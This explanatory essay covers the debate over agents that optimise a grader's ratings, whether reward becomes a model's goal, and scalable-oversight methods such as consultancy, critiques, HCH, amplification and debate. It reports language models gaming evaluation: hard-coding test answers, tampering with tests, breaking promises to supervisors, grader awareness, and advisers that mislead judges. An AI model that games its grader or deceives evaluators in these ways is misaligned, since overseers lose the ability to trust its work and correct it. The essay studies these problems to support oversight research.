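The grader doesn't have to exist physically. An agent can aim at the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while, even though Einstein is dead. So the definition doesn't require the agent to tamper with whatever produces its scores. It also doesn't specify how developers train the agent. They can reward a robot for touching a diamond without the robot aiming at the reward.

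People grade plans all the time without being grader-optimisers. Someone might think of five things to do with their brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. They want a fun day and use the grade to choose. If they learned that one plan only sounded fun and would lead to a dull afternoon, they would drop it. A grader-optimiser, whose sole aim is to find the plan they would rate as most fun, would keep it.

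This difference in aim affects how likely the agent is to run into the grader's mistakes. Someone who compares five plans will seldom come across one of the rare plans that fool them, but a grader-optimiser searches for those plans.

### Two children

Turner illustrates the difference with a mother whose son is getting into trouble at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well ("value-child"), or about choosing plans that she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well ("evaluation-child").

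At first both boys study and behave. Then evaluation-child gets to know his mother better. She has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans more highly if they keep her son near him, so evaluation-child studies a little less and spends more time around the gym. When he is much cleverer, he works out that if he writes a certain string of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of his mother returns a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. This is the best possible plan by his own standard. Value-child has no interest in writing the symbols because it isn't hard work.

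In Turner's more detailed story, value-child decides what to do without considering how anyone would grade his decision. He arrives at school and finds his friends talking about a video game. He predicts that the conversation will distract him in his maths class, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and starts to walk away.

Value-child can still make mistakes. One reader imagined him learning some neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him work harder. Turner accepts that this could happen, but value-child would want to avoid such an error, while evaluation-child is searching for errors in his mother's judgement.

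### Agent and grader at cross purposes

The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The agent's aim is a high output from the grader.
2. Any grader that people can build gives some bad plans higher scores than the good ones.
3. A capable agent looks for the highest-scoring plans, so it will find these.
4. A stronger grader makes fewer mistakes, but the agent keeps looking for the ones that remain.
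5. So the agent and the grader work against each other, however much developers improve the grader.

Turner was about 95% confident that developers won't train a grader that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent. He also noticed that the problem seems no easier for simple goals such as planting flowers, which suggests to him that the complexity of human values isn't the cause.

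The second step has exceptions. For example, a grader that gives 1 to a single listed plan and 0 to everything else can't be exploited. Turner therefore limits his claim to cases where developers want a plan they couldn't have written themselves. The claim also requires that the agent can find the bad plans.

The forum writer Wei Dai doubted that avoiding such agents solves as much as Turner hopes. People consider only a few plans at a time and don't try to fool themselves, yet they regularly invent or join cults and crazy ideologies. An AI as competent as a whole society might have to search as widely as that society does, and could come across as many dangerous ideas. Dai also noted that charity funders judge proposals from people who want their money, and nobody considers that hopeless. Turner answered that funders have to guard against such applicants because they already exist, but someone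 designing a system from scratch would be foolish to add them. His answer is convincing about deliberate exploitation but leaves Dai's first worry mostly unanswered.

### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind MONA, agreed that agents might trick their graders but asked what the alternative was. In the parable, the mother gives value-child exactly the values she intends. She might instead produce an "almost-value-child", who values challenging things that require hard work and signs up for harder and harder courses while his grades get worse.

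The same thing can happen when developers train an AI to make diamonds. If it puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera and they reward it because they think the diamonds are real, they may train it to want pictures of diamonds. Or the AI may come to value pretty, transparent rocks, and much later fill the universe with quartz. It would pursue the wrong value as hard as evaluation-child pursues high ratings. Shah argues that a fair comparison can't assume perfect values for one design and an imperfect grader for the other.

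Steven Byrnes made a similar objection. An AI may regard its quartz as a clever way to make diamonds, while its programmer thinks the AI has exploited a mistake. This conflict exists in both designs, but it is easy to overlook in Turner's preferred one because the programmer does not appear in it.

Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. Many people love their mothers for years, although there is no exactly correct form of that love. Likewise, someone obsessed with pink diamonds and someone obsessed with white ones would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent. His follow-up essay, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, argues that values guide such an agent's decisions, and that the agent isn't optimising against them. Shah wasn't persuaded, because a value for pictures of diamonds also guides decisions. Turner and Shah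 seem to have different errors in mind. An agent that cares about diamonds slightly less consistently than intended will probably still make some, but one that cares about pictures of diamonds may make none.

### Two problems or one

The commenter Charles Foster distinguished what an agent aims at from how developers get it to aim at that. Almost-value-child is a failure of the second step, and a grader-optimiser could fail in the same way if training made it aim at the wrong grader. But even with exactly the intended aim, a grader-optimiser has a further problem, because its grader must withstand everything the agent can think of.

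Suppose developers have an 80% chance of giving an agent whatever aim they choose, and a 50% chance of building a grader that withstands the agent's search. An agent with direct values turns out well 80% of the time, and a grader-optimiser, which needs both to succeed, 40% of the time.

Shah answered that these chances aren't independent. Developers who can judge an AI's plans accurately already have a good grader, while those who can't will reward some of the wrong plans and so instil the wrong values. On this view the 80% was too high, because it left out the chance of bad judgements during training. If both designs depend equally on accurate judgement, each succeeds 40% of the time.

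Shah also thought a good grader could examine the reasoning behind plans as well as score the finished plans, and could reject any plan that made the AI much smarter without improving the grader too. An agent with direct values needs similar caution as it gets smarter. He suspected, for example, that several people would destroy themselves if they could edit their own brains.

Shah conceded that his argument was loose. An 80% solution to the problem of judging plans might be enough to instil decent values, while a grader-optimiser might need one that works more than 99% of the time. This difference seems to be the main point in Turner's favour. Training requires good judgements about the plans an agent produces while it is still learning, whereas a grader-optimiser keeps testing its grader after it becomes more capable. This advantage shrinks if the agent deceives its evaluators during training.

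By the end, Foster still found direct values more promising on balance, and Shah still thought the question was open. Shah saw one clear use for an agent that aims at evaluations: helping people who don't yet know what they want to work it out. An agent with direct values needs someone to choose those values first. He also expected most AI systems in the near to medium term to have direct goals, even if developers trained them with elaborate forms of human evaluation.

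### What reward does to an agent

The robot that learned backflips from human comparisons seems to fit that expectation. In Foster's reading, it learned to do backflips, not to track the ratings that trained it. Turner argued more generally in 2022 that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to a reward, and that those processes needn't involve any thought of the reward.

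In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is dealing with rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens its habits of finding rubbish and putting it away. It may later learn that the button causes the rewards, but nothing has trained it to want the button pressed. It may even avoid pressing the button itself, because doing so would turn it into an agent that no longer cares about rubbish.

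Training selects for high reward, but Turner argued that this need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes and most people don't make that their aim in life. Training also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, an agent that likes red objects will do just as well as one that likes reward.

The philosophical literature has the same ambiguity. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx observed that people expect reward both to supply the signals that update an agent and to be the agent's goal. Turner claims that reward can supply those signals without being the goal.

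His argument was about methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning ahead. *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a much broader range of methods. A planner that searches for high predicted ratings aims at them, because its designers built it to.

Turner later withdrew part of his case. He had assumed that an agent begins training with no concept of reward, and so develops other goals first. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts. If reasoning about what its grader wants helps a model score well, reinforcement learning can strengthen that habit.

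### Cheating and wanting the grade

By 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for instance by writing in the expected answers to tests. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argued that this didn't refute his view, because a model that finds an unintended way to pass a test may care about passing the test and not about the reward that follows. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function, which the model did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

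One commenter on the essay replied that OpenAI's o3 seemed to be trying to "solve the task" in a sense closer to earning reward than to doing what people intended, since tampering with the tests could count as solving it. The commenter doubted that o3 would take direct control of its reward, but thought the trend could become dangerous for much the same reasons.

*Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, widens the category to models that care about being selected, including any that would give up reward to gain influence once deployed. It excludes rote habits such as hard-coding expected answers, but these may be getting less typical. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, earlier systems mostly found their tricks by accident, whereas recent models often reason about how someone will evaluate them and then cheat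 in several steps.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that aims for a good grade and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what models believed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents the grader preferred a certain coding style, $f$, and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, the measure is

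$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{leaders don't}) - R(\text{leaders want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

A positive result means the model sides with the grader over the second authority. The second authority is necessary because a model told only about the grader might infer that everyone wants the same thing. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

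Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then either keep that promise or break it to finish the task.

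| What the documents described | Promises broken, early version | Promises broken, late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so the 9% is the striking figure. The model mostly kept its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a test about falsifying regulatory reports.

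Training a model to exploit its rewards had a similar effect. On one coding style, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

The researchers checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but in three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to that model's weak training. The rise in the preference during o3's training is therefore better evidence than its size at any one point.

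Anthropic's more recent models also show signs of grader awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite the company's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of it in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model was using it to score well.

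Together these results make it hard to maintain that reward only shapes habits and never becomes something a model tries to get. A model might want high grades for their own sake, to avoid modification, or to gain influence later, and the belief experiments can't tell these motives apart.

### What would settle it

Turner has said what would make him concede that ordinary reinforcement learning produces a "reward optimiser". Someone must publish a case in which a model, choosing between getting reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without reward, takes the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The behaviour must come from standard training, and the model must try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. He predicts this won't happen.

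The late o3 version comes close to the first condition. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it kept its promise 91% of the time. But this result covers one kind of task, and the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general. Keeping a promise also doesn't interfere with the reward.

That last condition is stricter than Turner's definition of a grader-optimiser, which does not require tampering. A model could choose every answer by predicting what its grader would like and still not meet the condition. Such a model is already a problem for anyone who relies on the ratings. One commenter on his 2025 essay made a similar point, and asked what anyone should do differently if the model also had the goal of overwriting its reward. Another replied that developers would then need to worry more about securing the reward function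 and less about whether the model had learned some other goal.

Shah said he would change his mind about the two designs if someone described a way to instil good values without judging plans accurately, or a failure of grader-optimisers that had no equally likely counterpart in agents with direct values. Højmark and colleagues raise a possible failure of this kind: an agent that aims at grades has nothing to guide it when nobody is grading. An agent with good values would carry on as before, but so would an agent with the wrong values, such as one that wanted pictures of diamonds instead of real ones.

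## Letting the evaluator consult an AI adviser

Shah argued that people must judge an AI's plans accurately whichever kind of aim they want to give it. If they judge badly because they know too little, another AI could inform them before they rate a plan. An adviser could have told the person watching the robot hand that the hand was holding nothing. This is one form of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. The rating then also depends on the adviser, so it matters what developers reward the adviser for.

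### Consultancy

Consultancy is a simple protocol for studying this, and it deliberately makes the adviser unreliable. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used it with questions about science-fiction stories:

1. The judge sees a question and two possible answers, but can't read the story.
2. The researchers assign one answer at random to a consultant who has read the story, so the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.
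3. The consultant argues for that answer in up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 characters of quotation that the software marks as genuine.
4. The judge replies with questions or doubts, gives a probability for each answer, and either stops or asks for another round. Each extra round costs the judge a few points, which discourages them from carrying on until they have seen most of the story.

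They describe consultancy as a "worst-case variant" of RLHF. In both, a person deals with a single, more knowledgeable expert that is rewarded for being convincing. In consultancy, researchers make the expert argue for a false answer half the time so that they can study dishonest advice, which means a judge who always believes the consultant will be right exactly half the time. A chatbot trained with RLHF isn't told to defend falsehoods and may be right most of the time.

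### When persuasion carries information

Suppose the judge accepts the consultant's answer with probability $c$ when it is right and $w$ when it is wrong, and otherwise picks the other answer. The judge's accuracy is then

$$\tfrac12 c + \tfrac12(1-w) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{c-w}{2}$$

If $c$ and $w$ are both 80%, the judge is no more accurate than a coin toss, however much they feel they have learned. If the judge can detect half of the false arguments that would otherwise persuade them, perhaps by asking for a quotation that doesn't exist, $w$ falls to 40% and accuracy rises to 70%.

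Now suppose developers train the consultant to be more persuasive, and this raises $c$ to 90% and $w$ to 70%. The judge accepts the consultant's answer 80% of the time instead of 60%, but the judge's accuracy drops to 60%. Rewarding an adviser for being persuasive therefore improves the evaluation only if the reward helps true arguments more than false ones.

### Advisers that choose their answer

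In 2024 Fabien Roger proposed "open consultancy", in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Developers train the adviser to be as convincing as possible and then use whichever answer it picks. If the right answer is usually easier to argue for, the adviser should learn to pick it, even if it has no goal of being truthful.

Suppose the right answer is easier to argue for on 80 questions out of 100, with $c$ at 80% and $w$ at 40%, and the figures are reversed on the other 20. With assigned answers, the judge is right 70% of the time on the first group and 30% on the second, or 62% overall. An adviser that always picks the more convincing answer is right on every question in the first group and wrong on every question in the second, or 80% overall. Letting the adviser choose therefore removes the judge's random errors but makes the systematic ones worse.

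Akbir Khan, who works on debate, objected that there is no reason to expect the right answer to be more convincing when the judge hears only one side. He said he could argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one argument might accept it. Roger agreed that for very smart AIs his method would probably work less well than debate, where the judge can compare the arguments, but thought only experiments could show when this starts to matter. Another reply raised the concern that judges may defer to an adviser and stop checking it once it is usually right.

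### Written critiques

An adviser can also point out faults in an answer instead of defending one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to imitate human critiques of short summaries. When evaluators looked for faults in summaries of long passages, those who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more than those who saw none. In some summaries, the writer had planted a fault and made it hard to detect. Evaluators found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The critiques hardly changed the share of evaluators' criticisms that were valid.

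Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise improved faster. But even the large models seemed to detect faults that they left out of their critiques, and this gap didn't clearly shrink as models grew. This matters for fidelity because an evaluator can use only what is in the adviser's critiques.

OpenAI later trained a critic on people's ratings of its critiques. This raises the original problem again, because the critic may learn to invent convincing faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by paying programmers to insert subtle bugs into code before rating critiques of it, so the raters knew at least one bug that a good critique had to mention. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63% of the time, although the human reviewers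 typically spent about 50 minutes on each.

The critic still invented bugs fairly often. Programmers who edited its reviews produced more thorough reviews than programmers working alone, and invented fewer bugs than the critic alone. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on the improved ratings produces a better model. They warned that critics could introduce new consistent biases, which training might then exploit.

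### Advice that people follow too readily

More recent studies have separated the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong, and the results are less encouraging. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, with and without help from an AI fact-checker. They focused on 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about. People judged 69.3% of these correctly when working alone, and 73.3% when they saw the web searches and quotations the fact-checker had collected.

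When raters also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they did not do significantly better, because they followed it both when it was right and when it was wrong. With only the evidence, they did better when the fact-checker was right and no worse when it was wrong. This advantage disappeared after the raters had more practice, and by then showing them the full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

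A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), found the same problem on tasks closer to AI safety, such as spotting lies and dangerous plans. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Some participants saw three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. Others worked through a task that an AI had split into smaller ones.

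| Majority verdict of three people | Three candidate answers | Smaller tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the AI alone was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Accuracy rose by 7 to 12 points where the AI was right, so the overall figures hid most of the damage. An evaluator is most useful where the AI is wrong, so a small gain in overall accuracy can mean worse oversight. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't show that the assistance caused the change. On two of the eight sets of questions, the assistants also couldn't search the web, while the AI they were compared with could.

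AI judges have a similar weakness. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic helped a weaker AI judge in three of five pairs of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the judge did much less of its own checking once it had the critic's opinion.

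### Humans consulting HCH

Some questions are too large for a person to judge an answer, even with a critique that lists its faults. Christiano's idealised solution, described in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". The overseer, Hugh, can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as he would if he had the same machine. In effect, he can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano offers this as a precise way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly their considered judgement.

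Suppose Hugh has to choose between two designs for a city's transit system. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, split this question up in roughly the following way:

- Which design is better?
  - Which would be more useful?
    - Which passengers would each design serve badly?
    - How many people would use it?
  - Which would cost more?
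    - What did comparable projects cost?
    - How does this project differ from them?
  - What could go wrong with each?

One copy of Hugh looks up comparable projects without having to understand the whole plan. Another uses that answer to estimate the building costs, and the Hugh at the top decides how much money a more reliable service is worth. That last step is a value judgement with no outside score to guide it, so the standard is how Hugh combines the answers.

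The definition is circular, and a commenter pointed out that more than one set of answers might satisfy it. For example, every copy might return a message that persuades its reader to pass it on. Limiting the number of levels avoids this problem because the copies at the bottom have to answer without help.

### Training an AI to imitate it

Nobody can assemble thousands of copies of one person, so iterated amplification trains an AI to stand in for them. If $X_n$ is the AI after $n$ rounds, and $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_n)$ is a person $H$ answering questions with several copies of it to consult, the next round trains the AI so that

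$$X_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_n)$$

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification, because the AI learns to copy the assisted person's answers rather than to maximise a rating.

At first the AI answers at random and the person has to ignore it. It then learns to answer the questions that the person can answer alone. The person can now delegate those and answer slightly harder questions, which the AI learns next. If the person always asks three sub-questions and the AI copies the person's answers perfectly, after five rounds it does the work of $1+3+9+27+81=121$ people.

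Christiano and colleagues tested the training on five artificial problems. In one, the AI had to work out where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. A question about 32 shuffles, for example, can be split into two questions about 16. The AI learned all five problems almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a short program split up the questions instead of a person, so the experiment shows that the training can work but doesn't show whether people can split up real questions.

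HCH is faithful to Hugh only if he can split each question into parts he can judge, and if errors in the parts don't build up as their answers are combined.

### Whether people can split the question

Critics accept that many problems break down well into smaller ones, as production lines show. They object that the method needs nearly every problem to break down this way, at every level, and that a single important part that nobody can break down may spoil the answer. It is easy to list the costs of a transit system, for example, but much harder to break down the insight that makes a new scientific theory work.

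In principle, people could always get round this by running a program together, with each person acting as one switch in a computer. The result might be brilliant, but none of them would understand it, and the program could be the sort of AI they were trying to avoid. Each part therefore has to be small enough to judge and still mean something to the person judging it.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the AI still has something better to learn from. Copies can also work one after another, and they have no office politics or conflicting interests. A critic answers that many failings of human organisations could carry over, since the copies imitate humans. The reply is persuasive about efficiency, but it still depends on the copies helping at every stage, which the artificial problems can't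 test.

### Whether errors multiply

If each of 121 people independently has a 1% chance of making a mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 70%. Whether a mistake ruins the answer depends on whether anyone above notices it. In the artificial problems, the program returned a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent. Accuracy still fell slightly with each extra level, because a correct answer at one level needed several correct answers below it.

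Christiano proposes reducing random mistakes by repeating the work and taking a majority vote. With three independent attempts at each step, a 1% error rate falls to about 0.03%, and the chance of any mistake among the 121 steps falls to about 3.5%. But voting raises the error rate on questions that the system usually gets wrong, for example from 60% to 65%. Copies of one person are especially likely to make the same mistakes, such as falling for the same misleading argument.

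Christiano treats this as a separate problem of making the inputs that cause such failures much harder to find. Critics think a large enough system will come across them anyway, since it has to search for good answers. He replies that nothing in the process rewards the system for working against the person. That is a good reason to expect fewer deliberately misleading answers than in consultancy, but it offers less protection if the AI has learned the wrong aims or if the answers come from a hostile source.

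### Whether the evaluator keeps pace

All of these methods can fail if the AI being judged improves faster than the advice. Christiano discussed this in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. In Christiano's simple version, a planner proposes actions and a supervisor answers people's questions about them, such as whether turning on a machine will cool the room. People use these answers to decide the planner's reward. The planner and supervisor are parts of one network and learn from the same data.

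Alfour imagined a supervisor that helps people judge the effects of plans up to a day ahead. The planner then learns to plan years ahead and proposes a plan whose harm comes much later, and people approve it. Christiano asked what would give the planner this ability without also giving it to the supervisor. Alfour suggested that the planner might learn by acting, such as by trying ten teaching techniques it found online until one worked. Christiano answered that the supervisor would see the same ten results.

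Alfour still worried that the planner might come to rely on outside tools or build a successor, so that much of the thinking happened where the supervisor had no access. Christiano replied that building a successor is an action that people can evaluate with the supervisor's help. He added that if the only difficulty is that the next AI will be hard to align, someone still has to explain why any of these AIs would be hard to align.

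Christiano seems right that a shared network removes the most obvious reason for the supervisor to fall behind. But the supervisor may still fail to report information the network has learned, and Christiano said his own work concentrated on such cases. Saunders and colleagues trained models to write both summaries and critiques of them, and the critiques still seemed to omit some faults the models could detect. The supervisor could also turn out like the human simulator in the SmartVault. Christiano also warned that the planner might behave well only until it no longer needed a high reward.

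A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, cited by Elasky and colleagues, provides some evidence about advisers that do fall behind. It measured oversight in four games, including one about hidden flaws in code. Every method tested succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

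## Debate between two AIs in front of a human judge

An AI adviser can leave out whatever would hurt its case, and the human judge may never notice. Debate adds a second AI that gains by pointing out these omissions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AIs this way in *AI safety via debate*, in the hope that a person's verdict after hearing both sides would be close to their considered judgement, even on questions they couldn't answer alone.

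### Alaska or Bali

The basic game has four steps:

1. Both AIs see a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge picks the winner, on an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.

The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. If developers instead rewarded both debaters for seeming honest, both could do well by telling the same lie.

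Suppose a human judge asks two AIs, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and the judge can't tell whether a better place exists. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so he would win if the debate stopped there. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look right again. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The judge may have felt sure at several points, so the debate should end only when one side can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind.

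If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The debaters follow one line of argument and never discuss Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. A debater can win by refuting a single point, even if the opponent made several others. Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find this unnatural. They suggest that when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, debaters state how confident they are in each, so that an opponent can attack only overconfidence.

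### Counting primes

One of their mathematical examples shows how a large dispute can shrink to a small one. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 100. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check them all. The right answer is 25, but Alice claims 26.

Alice must say how many primes are in each half of the range, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. The second figure is one too high, so Bob challenges it. Alice splits that half again, and Bob again challenges the part with the extra prime. After six challenges they reach a single number, 91, which Alice says is prime. The judge finds that it is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. With a billion numbers, this would take about 30 challenges.

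An algorithm is polynomial-time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP is the class of problems for which such an algorithm can check a proof that the answer is yes. NP corresponds to a single adviser who hands the judge a proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes counting primes, because a program can go through the numbers one at a time and store only the running total.

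Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, debate lets a polynomial-time judge decide any problem in PSPACE. If $q$ is the question and $H$ the judge's procedure, one adviser and a debate correspond to

$$\exists x\; H(q,x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)$$

The first formula means that some proof $x$ convinces the judge. The second means that Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can respond, and so on until the judge sides with her. Researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

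A judge can also verify answers to PSPACE problems with a single adviser by asking it random questions, but this result fails when the judge's procedure has to consult human judgement, which can't be written as a formula. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give this as a reason to have two AIs compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended some single-adviser methods to computations that consult human judgement.

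### What the theorem assumes about people

In the theorem, the judge is an algorithm suited to the problem, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. The algorithm applies every step correctly, and neither prior opinions nor charm can affect its verdict. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and list ways in which people differ from the algorithm. For example, people tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion. They may also have to check whether one line of a proof follows from three others without knowing what many of the words mean.

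Irving and colleagues think that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve. They leave it to experiments to find out whether people reach that level.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) tested the method with a neural network as the judge instead of a human. The network was trained to recognise handwritten digits in MNIST images from six non-black pixels chosen at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters then saw the whole image and each claimed a digit, one honestly and the other falsely. They took turns revealing pixels, three each, and the judge chose the honest debater's digit 88.9% of the time. When the judge saw only four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

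The liar had to name its false digit at the start. Without this rule, it could change its story as pixels appeared, and the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Most successful lies claimed an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters couldn't reveal black pixels, so an honest debater had no way to show the gap where an 8 would have a line. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels themselves, and they chose their moves by searching with full access to the judge rather than being trained. The experiment therefore illustrates the game, but it is very weak evidence about debates in words before a person.

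### Whether lying is harder than exposing a lie

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is clearly true in the example about prime numbers. A false total requires a false subtotal, which requires a false claim about some number, and Bob can trace the falsehood down to that number.

Ordinary facts can constrain a liar in a similar way. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a photograph that the judge can't see. Alice truthfully says that one spot is a cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would continue above or below it, so Bob needs another lie. By contrast, if they dispute how a coin landed and the judge never sees the coin, the truth gives neither side an advantage.

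Even when a lie conflicts with other facts, the opponent may fail to find the conflict, or the judge may fail to recognise it.

### Errors that neither debater can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the first kind of failure in 2020, after it had come up in experiments, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater makes an argument containing an error that neither debater can find.

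Suppose someone multiplies two enormous primes to get a number $N$. A quick test shows both debaters that $N$ isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that $N$ is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of $N$ into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but he can't tell which one, because there is no known efficient way for an ordinary computer to find the factors. If he guesses, he will probably challenge a true claim. If he guesses right, Alice splits that range into ten more. His chance of guessing right five times in a row is 1 in 100,000.

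Bob tells the judge that Alice's argument is wrong but cannot say where the error is. Siding with Alice would reward a lie. But if the judge sided with Bob whenever he insisted that there was an error somewhere, Bob could defeat any long argument, including a correct one. In this example Bob could ask the judge to run the quick test, but other questions may have no such test. The 2018 theorem avoids the problem only because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find the factor.

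### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits the work an honest debater has to do. One debater, Alice, writes out a complete argument in steps a person could check. The other, Bob, names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A human rater judging a contract drafted by an AI might look at only a few sentences, however long the contract is.

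The main theorem covers any problem whose solution people could verify in a polynomial number of steps, even if that would take them far too long in practice. For these problems, the honest debater can always win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. The protocol uses cross-examination, in which a debater or judge can question copies of a debater that can't see each other's answers. This makes it harder for a liar to adapt its story, much as requiring the digit debaters to commit to their claims did.

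The paper also covers judgements that people disagree about. Suppose an AI is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves one out because it considers the study's method flawed. It must predict what percentage of people would agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If the opposing AI objects, human raters look at the study, and the first AI wins if roughly 75% of them agree.

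Small errors in many such predictions could add up. The theorem therefore assumes that if each judgement's probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most $K$ times as much. The number of human judgements needed grows with $K^2$. Even with $K=1$, the "constant" number of human judgements that the published protocol needs to settle one disputed step is in the millions.

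This protocol stops Alice's trick with $N$, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor and would never finish. But it also rules out honest arguments that are too long to write out. The theorem assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may be too much to expect.

### A prover and an estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later protocol that again lets the debaters skip most of the argument. Bob now only has to estimate how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, rather than find her error.

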